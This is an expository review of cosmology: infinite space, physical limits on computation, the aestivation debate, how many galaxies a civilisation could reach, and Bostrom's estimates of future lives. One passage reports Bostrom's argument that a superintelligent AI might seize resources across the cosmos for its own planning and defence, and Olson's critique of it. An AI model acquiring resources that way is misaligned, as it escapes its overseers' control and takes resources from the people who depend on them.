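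Another objection is that scientists never expected to deduce the structure of the universe from observations. Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, argues that the theorems rule out only deduction and do little to weaken the inductive reasons for preferring one spacetime to another. In an exchange on Leiter Reports (2025), a critic likewise treated the result as ordinary scepticism, since any empirical claim could in principle be false. Manchak answers this kind of objection by saying that his alternatives come from our best theory of spacetime, unlike the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago.

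Norton's point is a good reason to ignore chains of wormholes, for which nobody has any evidence. It helps much less with the choice between infinite flat space and a very large torus, because both are uniform and obey the same equations, and neither requires exotic physics. The philosopher Patrick James Ryan notes that the global topology of space remains undetermined even if we assume the cosmological principle. Choosing between them by induction requires a reason to think that one is more probable, and the theories of the early universe that might supply this reason disagree.

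### Arguments against physical infinities

Some physicists and philosophers reject an infinite universe on principle, because they think nothing in nature can be infinite. Ellis is the most persistent defender of this view in cosmology. He and Stoeger quote the mathematician David Hilbert, who wrote that "the infinite is nowhere to be found in reality". In *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, Ellis argues that infinity is a quantity that can never be attained, rather than a very large number, and so will never occur physically. He adds that the infinities in some inflationary models come from assuming that space was already infinite, which he sees no reason to assume. He also appeals to string theory, in which the extra dimensions are small and compact. He argues that if all dimensions are alike, the three large ones should be compact too.

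Ellis is right that a process starting from something finite cannot reach infinity in a finite time, but a space that has always been infinite did not have to become infinite. The appeal to string theory is suggestive, but it depends on an unconfirmed theory and on treating dimensions alike even though their sizes differ. Hilbert's statement came from his work on the foundations of mathematics and is not a result about space.

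The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues on her blog, Backreaction (2020), that an element of a theory exists in the scientific sense only if it is necessary to describe observations. Nobody can measure infinity, so she concludes that no observation requires it and that it does not exist in that sense. This is a good reason not to call infinite space an established fact, but it does not support a finite universe, because current observations do not require any particular finite volume either.

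*Taking physical infinity seriously* (2016) distinguishes two uses of infinity that these arguments tend to confuse. A measurable quantity, such as the energy of an atom, must have a finite value, and physicists rightly treat an infinite result as a sign of error. But the number of possible values can be infinite. By the same reasoning, every measurable distance and density in an infinite universe would be finite, so infinite space would not produce the kind of infinity that signals an error.

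Tegmark helped to develop the case for infinite space from eternal inflation, but in *Infinity Is a Beautiful Concept — And It's Ruining Physics* he writes that the existence of anything truly infinite is an untested assumption. He distinguishes the infinitely big from the infinitely small, and either could exist without the other. Space could extend forever even if every finite region had only a finite number of states, and it could close on itself and be finite in size even if it were perfectly continuous.

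## Calculated limits on computation, and which universe they bound

Nobody knows whether space is infinite, but physicists have been able to calculate finite limits on how much computation "the universe" can perform because each calculation covers only part of space. The two best-known limits are easy to confuse because both are close to 10¹²⁰. One applies to all the computation that could have happened in the observable universe up to now, and the other to what a single observer could still compute in the future.

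### How energy limits the speed of change

A computer has to keep each bit in something physical, such as the spin of an atomic nucleus. Flipping the bit means moving that object into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Quantum physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time

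t = πħ / 2E

to reach an orthogonal state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a sum of components with definite energies Eₙ, each of which rotates at a rate proportional to its energy. If pₙ is the weight of each component, the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

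S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

and the two states are orthogonal when S is zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the components gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1.

One joule of energy allows a system to change state up to about 6 × 10³³ times per second if it flips between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that the maximum rate is half as large for a long sequence of different states. Dividing the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total rate unchanged.

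The theorem holds, but few systems reach the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that do, and shows that no system in a "faithful" state, where every possible state of the system has some probability, can be among them. This rules out anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, argues that a limit on how fast a system changes state does not by itself limit how fast it computes. He designed a quantum system that spreads a computation over many logical steps at once, as a broad wave moving along a line of G steps. The wave at any moment overlaps heavily with the wave a little earlier, so it passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is. The number of steps per second for a given energy therefore has no upper limit. Jordan concludes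 that energy alone does not cap computing speed, and that a cap also requires limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. His design uses at least one quantum bit per step, so a region with finite memory could not keep increasing its speed this way indefinitely. Still, limits based on 2E/πħ strictly apply only to changes between distinguishable states, and the number of logical steps could in principle be higher.

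### Lloyd's limit on the past

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), applied this rate to all the matter inside the particle horizon. He took the volume as roughly c³t³, where t is the age of the universe. With matter of density ρ, the energy is ρc² × c³t³, and the rate is about ρc⁵t³/ħ changes per second. Matter in a comoving volume keeps nearly the same energy as space expands, so the rate has been roughly constant, and multiplying by the age gives

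operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ

Lloyd used a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years, or 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds. In metres, kilograms and seconds, c⁵ is 2.4 × 10⁴² and t⁴ is about 10⁷⁰, so

(10⁻²⁷ × 2.4 × 10⁴² × 10⁷⁰) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹⁹

which Lloyd rounds to 10¹²⁰. The formula has a simpler form in a universe close to the critical density, where ρ is roughly 1/Gt² and G is Newton's constant. The number of operations is then about (t/t_P)², the square of the age of the universe measured in Planck times of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

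Lloyd deliberately ignored factors of a few, such as the 2/π in the rate and the 4π/3 in the volume of a sphere. The largest omission is the expansion of space, which makes the volume 38 times larger. With these factors restored and the matter density taken from Ord's values, the matter in the observable universe has an energy of 8.5 × 10⁷⁰ joules and could have performed about 2 × 10¹²² operations. So 10¹²⁰ is not a strict ceiling, though the rounding hardly matters to someone who only needs an enormous finite number.

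The early universe adds little to the total number of operations. Radiation loses energy as space expands, so the energy in a comoving volume was higher in the past, and it grows without limit as t approaches zero. But the universe spent so little time at those energies that the total still converges, to at most twice what the same energy in matter would have given. For inflation, Lloyd estimates between 10⁸ and 10³² operations.

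Lloyd calculated the number of bits from the highest entropy the matter could have, which it would reach if all of it turned into radiation. The energy density of radiation is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, and its entropy density is proportional to the third power. The number of bits is therefore roughly the number of operations to the power 3/4, or 10⁹⁰. If gravity can store information too, the area bound raises the figure to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Lloyd cautions that a reliable figure will require a quantum theory of gravity.

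Lloyd gives three interpretations of these numbers. The simplest is that they limit past computation. Even if all the matter in the observable universe had formed one computer from the start, it could have performed no more operations than this by now. For comparison, he generously estimated that all human-made computers had performed about 10³¹ operations by 2001.

The numbers are also lower limits for simulation, because a quantum computer that directly simulated the history of the observable universe would need at least as many bits and operations as that history contains. A simulation that left out detail could need fewer, and one that covered all of space would need more.

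Lloyd's most controversial interpretation treats the universe as a computer that has actually performed these operations. He counts one operation whenever part of the universe turns through an angle of π/2 in its space of quantum states. But energy sets only the maximum rate of change, and a system can have plenty of energy without changing. Margolus and Levitin's example is an isolated atom at rest in a state of exact energy, which never reaches a state distinguishable from its initial one. Nearly all the energy in Lloyd's sum is the rest mass of particles. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, explain that quantum computers reach the limit if E is the energy of the interactions that carry out the steps, which is much less than the machine's total energy.

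### Krauss and Starkman's limit on the future

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), asked how much information one observer could process from now on. They assumed that dark energy is constant and, to keep the mathematics simple, that it already dominates the expansion. H is then constant and the event horizon lies at the Hubble radius, c/H.

The observer first needs energy. Krauss and Starkman imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they reach into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam it back to the observer. Because this is a round trip, they can collect energy only from within half the distance to the event horizon, a region with one eighth of the volume inside the horizon.

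The radiation also loses energy to expansion on the way back. If the matter was at a fraction x of the distance to the horizon, the fraction of its energy that arrives is

(1 − 2x) / (1 − x)

This is two thirds for matter a quarter of the way to the horizon and zero for matter at the halfway point. Krauss and Starkman add up the shells and get another factor of one eighth, so the observer collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules out of 2.2 × 10⁶⁹.

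The second factor of one eighth is too small. Krauss and Starkman's integral uses the density of matter after expansion has thinned it out, but multiplies it by today's volume. Expansion doesn't destroy matter, so each comoving shell should keep its full mass. The fraction is then about 1/22, roughly three times their figure. They themselves estimate that allowing for matter's effect on the expansion would double their figure. These corrections change the result by no more than about a factor of ten.

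The next step uses a principle that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, established in the early 1960s. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so the lost distinction has to survive somewhere in the surroundings, as an increase in entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, this costs at least

kT ln 2

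of energy, which ends up as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reilly and Lloyd put the cost of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, tens of thousands of times more.

Erasure is cheaper in the cold, but an accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero. Its event horizon gives off faint thermal radiation, as a black hole's does, with a temperature of

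T = ħH / 2πk ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin

A computer can stay colder than this only by spending energy continuously. The lowest lasting price of an erasure is therefore about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, and

3.5 × 10⁶⁷ / 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

This is well below the entropy of the horizon itself, about 3 × 10¹²². Krauss and Starkman add that Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every 18 months, could not continue for more than 600 years. Over that time, computing power would double 400 times, increasing by a factor of more than 10¹²⁰.

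Their limit applies to erased bits, not logical steps. Only irreversible operations have to release heat, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to carry out any computation reversibly. A reversible computer still makes errors, though, and correcting them means removing the entropy they introduce, which Reilly and Lloyd put at about ε log(1/ε) bits per step for an error rate ε. With one error per million steps, a computer has to erase one bit about every 47,000 steps, so 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures would allow about 6 × 10¹²⁴ steps. The total is larger but still finite, unless the error rate can fall towards zero without limit.

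Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the energy where it is. Machines could compute with the matter they find and send home only their results, which avoids the loss of energy in transit. But each machine has to finish while its message can still get back. A machine at a fraction x of the distance to the horizon has a working time of

(1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x]

This is 2.2 Hubble times, or about 32 billion years, a tenth of the way out, and zero at the halfway point. A central computer has no such deadline and can use its energy arbitrarily slowly. Krauss and Starkman applied the Margolus–Levitin rate to each machine, added up the results, and found that the distributed network processes about one sixth as many bits as the central computer. Their comparison leaves out the factor of ln 2 in Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, and including it brings the fraction closer to one ninth.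 The comparison also counts changes of state in the network but erasures in the central computer, so it is only a rough guide to which arrangement is better.

### Why the two numbers nearly agree

Lloyd multiplied an energy by the age of the universe and divided by ħ. Krauss and Starkman divided an energy by kT. At the horizon temperature kT is ħH/2π, so their calculation is equivalent to multiplying the energy by 1/H and dividing by ħ, apart from a numerical factor. At present 1/H is 14.4 billion years, close to the universe's age of 13.8 billion years, so both results are roughly the square of that age measured in Planck times.

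| | Lloyd | Krauss and Starkman |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Observable universe | Out to half the distance to the event horizon |
| Period | Big Bang to now | Now to the infinite future |
| What it counts | Changes of state | Erased bits |
| Published value | 10¹²⁰ | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ |
| Value with the dropped factors restored | 2 × 10¹²² | about three times higher |
| If calculated at a later date | Higher | Lower |

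Lloyd's rounding lowered his figure by a factor of about 200, which makes the match closer than it should be. The remaining resemblance depends on when we live. In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe* (2004), Davies compared the information in the observable universe with the capacity of the final event horizon. He attributed their similar sizes to the familiar coincidence that we live at about the time when dark energy is replacing matter as the dominant component of the universe.

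The same explanation applies here, and the agreement will not last. Once dark energy dominates, seven eighths of the unbound matter inside the event horizon moves out of reach each time cosmic distances double. A civilisation that began collecting energy one doubling later would have a limit one eighth as high, while more operations could have taken place in its past.

### Why neither number limits the whole universe

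If space is infinite and contains matter throughout, the total number of operations is infinite, since each region the size of the observable universe adds another 10¹²⁰. If space is finite, the total is finite but larger than Lloyd's figure. For example, a closed universe with 800 times the volume of the observable part would allow nearly 10¹²³ operations, using Lloyd's rounded figure.

A single computation cannot draw on all of this. Its answer appears at some place and time, and only events in the past light cone of that point can have contributed to it. If dark energy is constant, no past light cone reaches further than 62.9 billion light-years in comoving distance. Any answer that arrives on a definite date therefore depends on a finite amount of energy used over a finite time. Infinite space could contain infinitely many computers, but no computer could collect all their results. Lloyd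 makes the same point about regions separated by inflation, which could not communicate and so could not share a computation.

### Arguments that rely on the numbers

Davies, a physicist, has used these limits to argue that life is an emergent phenomenon, with principles of its own that do not follow from the physics of its parts. Critics reply that the laws governing the atoms already fix everything a living thing does, at least in principle. Davies answers, following Landauer, that a law of physics should not rely on calculations that nothing in the universe could perform. On this view, if predicting a system from its atoms would take more than 10¹²⁰ bits of processing, the atoms' laws do not determine its behaviour in any meaningful sense, and additional principles could also apply.

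Davies then estimates how complex such a system must be. A chain of n amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, has 20ⁿ possible sequences, or about 10^(1.3n). If each amino acid can take five orientations, each sequence has about 10^(0.7n) possible shapes, for a total of 10^(2n) structures. This exceeds 10¹²⁰ when n is more than 60. If only sequences are counted, the threshold is 92. Small proteins typically contain about 100 amino acids, and Davies finds the agreement striking.

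For this argument, Davies defines "universe" as a causal region and explicitly leaves open whether space as a whole is finite. This is the right choice because resources that could never contribute to the same calculation can't help make a prediction. The exact region hardly affects the result, since making the limit a hundred times larger raises the threshold by only one amino acid. The argument is weakest in its counting, because 10^(2n) is the number of possible structures for all proteins n amino acids long, while predicting what one particular protein does requires only its own sequence. Davies concedes that the shapes can be partly compressed and that real proteins fold much faster than they could by searching through every shape. Even if his figures were right, someone who thinks that physical laws hold whether or not anyone can calculate their consequences has no reason to accept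 the conclusion.

Davies's *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* (2007) extends the idea to the laws of physics. If information is more fundamental than matter, he argues, no law can be more precise than the roughly 10¹²² bits available in a causal region allow. Ordinary quantum mechanics seems to exceed this limit, because describing n entangled two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, and 2ⁿ passes 10¹²² when n is a little over 400. Davies suggests that quantum mechanics might fail for complicated states of more than about 400 particles, perhaps through errors that no error-correcting scheme could remove.

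He qualifies the suggestion heavily. The count of numbers depends on how one describes the state, and many useful states have short descriptions, just as a short program can generate endless digits of π. The algorithms people want to run on quantum computers start from such states. His limit would therefore apply mainly to states that nobody could specify, which makes it very hard to test.

Inflation offers a better test, because the limit was much smaller in the early universe. For inflation at about 10⁻³⁴ seconds, Davies calculates that distances could have grown by a factor of at most 10¹⁹. He calls this marginally consistent with Guth's original proposal, which required a factor of at least 10²⁰. But cosmologists usually invoke sixty e-folds, which is a factor of 10²⁶. Either inflation happened later than Davies assumes, when the limit was higher, or the limit does not constrain physical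 law as he supposes.

Davies also treats the two horizons as interchangeable, and describes the event horizon as having roughly the same radius as the particle horizon. The particle horizon is actually nearly three times as far away. The difference is too small to change an argument about powers of ten, but which horizon is relevant depends on the claim. The particle horizon is the relevant one for how precise physical laws have been so far, because that concerns the past, and the event horizon is the relevant one for what a future quantum computer could do.

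Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, similarly mixes two time spans. He proposes that physics should cover whatever can be computed in the age of the universe, and that anything beyond this is metaphysics. He supports the definition with Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations, which cover only the past. But when he considers whether a being with infinite computing power could be physical, he turns to what the universe can compute over its whole lifetime. That total depends on how the universe continues to expand, and Lloyd's number does not include future operations.

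Buono (2026), in *The Observer World*, applies the limits to cryptography. Theories of security usually assume that an attacker sees an entire encrypted message. Buono considers attackers who see only some feature of it, such as how many zeros and ones it contains, and ranks these "observers" by how much they see. The highest is an ideal observer who sees everything, which Buono argues no physical observer could equal, because one could have at most 10¹²² bits and carry out at most 10¹²¹ operations. The limit on operations comes from the energy and age of the observable universe.

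An attacker starting today can't use past operations or matter beyond the event horizon, so the relevant limit is Krauss and Starkman's. That limit applies only if the attacker can send machines across billions of light-years. At one erased bit per guess, 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures are enough to try every key up to 399 bits long, and reversible computing would extend this somewhat. Choosing the wrong region therefore changes the practical conclusion very little. Buono presents the links to physics as open questions, and the theorems do not depend on them.

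It takes 203 bits to number every Planck time since the Big Bang and about 402 bits to number every operation. The second figure is about twice the first because the number of operations is roughly the square of the number of Planck times, as in Lloyd's simplified formula. Buono mistakenly attributes the difference to the factor of 2 in the Margolus–Levitin rate, but doubling the number of operations adds only one bit.

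### Waiting for a colder universe

Krauss and Starkman assume that the observer computes at the final temperature of the universe. At the present temperature of the cosmic microwave background, 2.7 kelvin, the same energy would allow only about 10⁹⁰ erasures. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations would therefore gather resources early and then wait for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the term for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and offer it as an explanation of why we see no aliens. Freeman Dyson had earlier suggested hibernation as a way to make a civilisation's energy last longer.

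The background temperature falls as space expands, until it reaches a minimum set by radiation from the event horizon. Sandberg and colleagues expect this to happen in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is now. They estimate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone would support more computation at that time than all the matter in the observable universe could support today. Further delay would no longer reduce the energy needed for each erasure, so the civilisation would have a reason to stop waiting.

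The full gain would be hard to achieve, because a working computer heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running near the final temperature, would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature bits fail mainly through quantum tunnelling, so further cooling does not help. The gain over the present temperature would then be a few hundred million, and the supercluster's ordinary matter would provide enough energy for about 10⁹³ erasures.

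Large black holes are already colder than the cosmic microwave background. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that such black holes could serve as heat sinks, and their formula gives a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin for one of a billion solar masses. A civilisation with access to one could erase bits now using little energy.

Charles Bennett, who developed reversible computing, makes a more basic objection with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the gap between a system's actual entropy and the highest entropy it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature.

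Suppose a civilisation owns a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and move the unwanted entropy into the cold body. It can continue until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the initial entropy of the two bodies together and S_max is the highest they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the cosmic background does not appear, because no heat goes there. An ideal engine is also reversible, so erasing these bits today sacrifices nothing that would be available later.

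According to Bennett and colleagues, Sandberg and colleagues reach a different answer because they implicitly assume that a civilisation's stores can supply energy but can't absorb entropy. On that assumption, all waste entropy has to go into the background, so a colder background is better. But the present universe is full of stars, gas and planets that are far from equilibrium with one another and could absorb a great deal of entropy.

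Waiting becomes worthwhile only after everything within reach has settled to a single temperature, T_R. The only remaining resource is then the difference between T_R and the temperature T of the background. For a store with heat capacity C, the number of bits this difference can erase is

(C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

If the civilisation waits until the background is ten times colder than the store, the second bracket is 6.7. If it instead follows the background down in a hundred equal proportional steps, using up each small temperature difference as it appears, the total is only 0.03, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller. At that stage, waiting is beneficial, just as Sandberg and colleagues describe.

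Even then, the civilisation could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using it as a cold body. It could repeat this for as long as it had spare matter for containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait before it controls all accessible matter and has brought it to equilibrium. They warn that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, and that a finite supply of background radiation might invalidate both sides' calculations.

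The objection from Bennett and colleagues removes the main reason to expect sleeping aliens now, but it does not change Krauss and Starkman's limit. Krauss and Starkman reach the same 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits by calculating the highest entropy that the collected energy could have at the horizon temperature. A civilisation could use part of that capacity early without losing the rest, though reaching the full figure would still require a final stage of computing in the cold. Both sides consider only matter that a civilisation can reach, so the same region matters in either case. Bennett and colleagues think that the falling temperature gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much of that matter as possible, including cold, inert matter that would be useless in a non-expanding universe.

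## How much of the universe a civilisation could reach

The event horizon limits the matter and energy a civilisation could reach. Within that limit, the amount depends on how fast its ships travel, when they leave and whether anything has to come back. Ord starts from the affectable universe, the region that a signal sent now could eventually reach. It extends 16.5 billion light-years from us and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Almost every practical requirement lowers that number, in some cases by a factor of a thousand or more.

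### From galaxies to usable matter

The galaxy counts come from a published estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light-years on a side. Multiplying this density by volume gives about 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe and 17.5 billion in the affectable universe. Ord rounds the second figure to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. Astronomers may find many more small, faint galaxies, which would raise both counts but lower the mass of the average galaxy.

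Ord also puts the number of affectable stars at between 10²¹ and 10²³, with an average mass half that of the Sun. The upper figure is too high, because that many stars would weigh 10⁵³ kilograms, while all the matter in the region weighs only about 4 × 10⁵² kilograms at the density he uses. He also says that 98% of this matter is either dark matter or the thin plasma between galaxies. The remaining 2% is enough for about 9 × 10²⁰ stars, slightly below the bottom of his range. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, which is within this limit.

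Nobody knows a use for dark matter, and the plasma may be too thin to collect, so perhaps only a fiftieth of the matter is usable. How much energy it would provide depends on the technology. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter spiralling into a black hole radiates about 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could exploit this would get at least 57 times as much energy from the same stars.

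### Ships slower than light

A ship that always travels at a fraction F of the speed of light covers F times the comoving distance light does, so it can reach F³ of the volume light can reach. At half the speed of light, that is an eighth of the affectable universe, or 2.5 billion galaxies. At 10%, it is a thousandth, or 20 million galaxies. The rule becomes unreliable below about 2% of the speed of light, because such slow ships never get far enough for the local clumping of galaxies to average out. Below about 0.2%, a ship launched from the Earth's neighbourhood could not escape the Milky Way.

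A coasting ship passes each successive galaxy more slowly, because the expansion of the universe reduces its momentum just as it stretches the wavelength of light. The ship can avoid this by stopping along the way and accelerating again. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) assumes that settlement spreads from galaxy to galaxy in this way. Olson's earlier paper, *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), tested the assumption on a set of 44,215 galaxies. The home galaxy sends self-replicating spacecraft to every galaxy within a fixed radius, 148 of them in his example, and each newly settled galaxy does the same. The route to a distant galaxy is slightly longer than a straight line, but the frontier still advances at a nearly constant speed. The stops add little to the travel time because each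 crossing takes millions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider the opposite strategy, in which a civilisation launches a probe directly at each reachable galaxy and lets it coast all the way. At half the speed of light, coasting roughly halves the distance a probe can travel, so the reachable volume is about an eighth of what the F³ rule gives.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Reach if ships keep up their speed (billion light-years) | Reach if ships coast (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached by coasting |
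|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

The last column includes only bright galaxies, of which Armstrong and Sandberg count 170 billion in the observable universe. Using Ord's density would more than double the numbers in that column.

Their speeds depend on how a probe can stop. A fixed launcher near the Sun can supply the initial push, but the probe has to carry its own fuel for braking, and the relativistic rocket equation determines how much:

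v/c = tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁))

Here v is the speed the rocket must lose, m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after braking, and u is its effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. For nuclear fission, u is about 0.04. To deliver a 30-gram self-copying machine, a fission probe travelling at half the speed of light has to weigh 31 tonnes, and one travelling at 80% has to weigh 32 million tonnes. The paper therefore assigns fission rockets to the slowest probes, fusion to the middle group and antimatter to the fastest.

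Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the most demanding of these launches, which uses fusion rockets, would take six hours of the Sun's output, collected by a swarm of mirrors made from the planet Mercury. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still brief compared with the journey. The plan is more sensitive to rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. They concede that with ten times as many large dust grains, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The event horizon would then have little effect on how much a civilisation could use.

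The estimate rightly covers only the region the probes can reach. Including every galaxy in the observable universe would have made the total 41 times too high for the fastest probes and nearly 1,500 times too high for the slowest.

### Results that have to come home

Settlers can travel the full distance their speed allows only if they never have to return home or send anything back. Otherwise, even at the speed of light, they can go only half as far, which leaves an eighth of the volume, or about 2 billion galaxies. Ord treats this as a generous upper limit on the matter a civilisation could ever gather in one place. A more modest option is to move to a large natural cluster such as Virgo, where gravity will hold around 1,000 galaxies together as the rest of the universe recedes.

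Olson extends the calculation to slower ships and longer conversations. Suppose that ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light and that, after they arrive at distance R, n messages pass between the colony and home at the speed of light. The journey uses up R/v of the distance that light can still cover, and the messages use nR, so

R/v + nR = R_max

where R_max is the affectable radius. The share of the settled volume from which n messages are possible is then

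1 / (1 + vn)³

For a single message home, the share is an eighth for ships near the speed of light, a half for ships at 26% of that speed, and three quarters for ships at 10%. Requiring a report home therefore reduces a slow civilisation's reach by a much smaller proportion than a fast one's, because slow ships stay close enough for most of their messages to arrive.

Nearby galaxies can exchange many messages before expansion separates them. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away.

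These distances affect which reasons for expanding make sense. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an artificial superintelligence might gather resources across the cosmos even if it cared only about its home planet, because they could improve its planning and defences. Olson points out that this motive applies only to distances from which a colony can still send something back. Up to seven eighths of the volume within reach would be useless to such a system. Expansion would continue further only if someone valued the distant settlements for their own sake, or if each colony had its own reasons to settle nearby regions.

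After roughly 150 billion years, even light leaving the Local Group will never reach the nearest galaxies outside it. Two earlier simulations gave 100 and 175 billion years. From then on, a civilisation still in the Local Group could reach only its 55 galaxies, which will eventually merge into one.

| Requirement | Galaxies available |
|---|---|
| Visible from Earth now (the observable universe) | 400 billion |
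| Reachable at the speed of light | 20 billion |
| Reachable at the speed of light, with a return or a report home | 2 billion |
| Reachable at 10% of the speed of light | 20 million |
| Reachable at 10% of the speed of light, with a report home by radio or laser | 15 million |
| Reachable after about 150 billion years | 55 |

### The cost of delay

The affectable radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the affectable volume shrinks each year by three parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. About three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, pass out of reach.

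Ord nevertheless sees little reason to hurry, because for most purposes the proportion of galaxies lost matters more than the absolute number. A delay of a million years puts about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. The loss becomes large only at around a billion years, when it is 20%, and it reaches about 80% at ten billion. These percentages are nearly the same for slower ships, because a lower speed shrinks the reachable region by about the same proportion whatever the departure date.

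A small increase in speed can make up for a very long delay. Raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light increases the reachable volume by 6%, which offsets a delay of more than 300 million years. A civilisation could also use the delay to make its ships more reliable or to decide what to do with the galaxies it reaches. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg likewise described the universe's expansion as a ticking clock with "a rather slow tick".

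In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates a different loss, the one caused by delay. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so delay wastes energy that could have supported people. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxy clusters that contains our galaxy, has 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. One star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. With only biological humans, ten billion to a star, each second still loses more than 10¹³ potential lives.

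These figures do not depend on galaxies crossing the event horizon. The Virgo cluster, 50 million light-years away, will stay within reach of a light signal for about another 100 billion years. Bostrom chose a small region because it was large enough to make his point and a larger one was more likely to contain other civilisations. Extending the calculation to the roughly 10²¹ stars of the affectable universe would multiply the loss by up to 100 million.

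His main conclusion would survive that change because it depends on the proportion lost, so the size of the region cancels out. Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the waste seems to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1% of what they could provide, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the loss is calculated from the horizon instead, the acceptable delay is even longer, because it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the affectable volume.

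The argument for patience assumes that future lives count equally whenever they occur. Bostrom notes that someone who cares mainly about people already alive has a reason to want faster progress, since those people might otherwise die before they benefit. The rate of loss depends on starlight being the main source of energy. If a civilisation could convert even a few per cent of the mass of ordinary matter into energy, as Ord suggests it might with black holes, the starlight that escaped before it arrived would be insignificant compared with its total supply.

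### Estimates for the whole reachable region

*Superintelligence* uses a much larger region than the 2003 paper. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) repeats the book's estimates of future lives and cites Armstrong and Sandberg for the number of reachable stars, between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. These stars would be enough for about 10³⁵ biological human lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones.

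The first figure assumes that a tenth of 10²⁰ stars have a habitable planet, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. That gives 10¹⁹ × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives. For digital minds, the book estimates that computers running on starlight could perform 10⁸⁵ operations in all. At 10²⁷ operations for each hundred-year life, that is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives.

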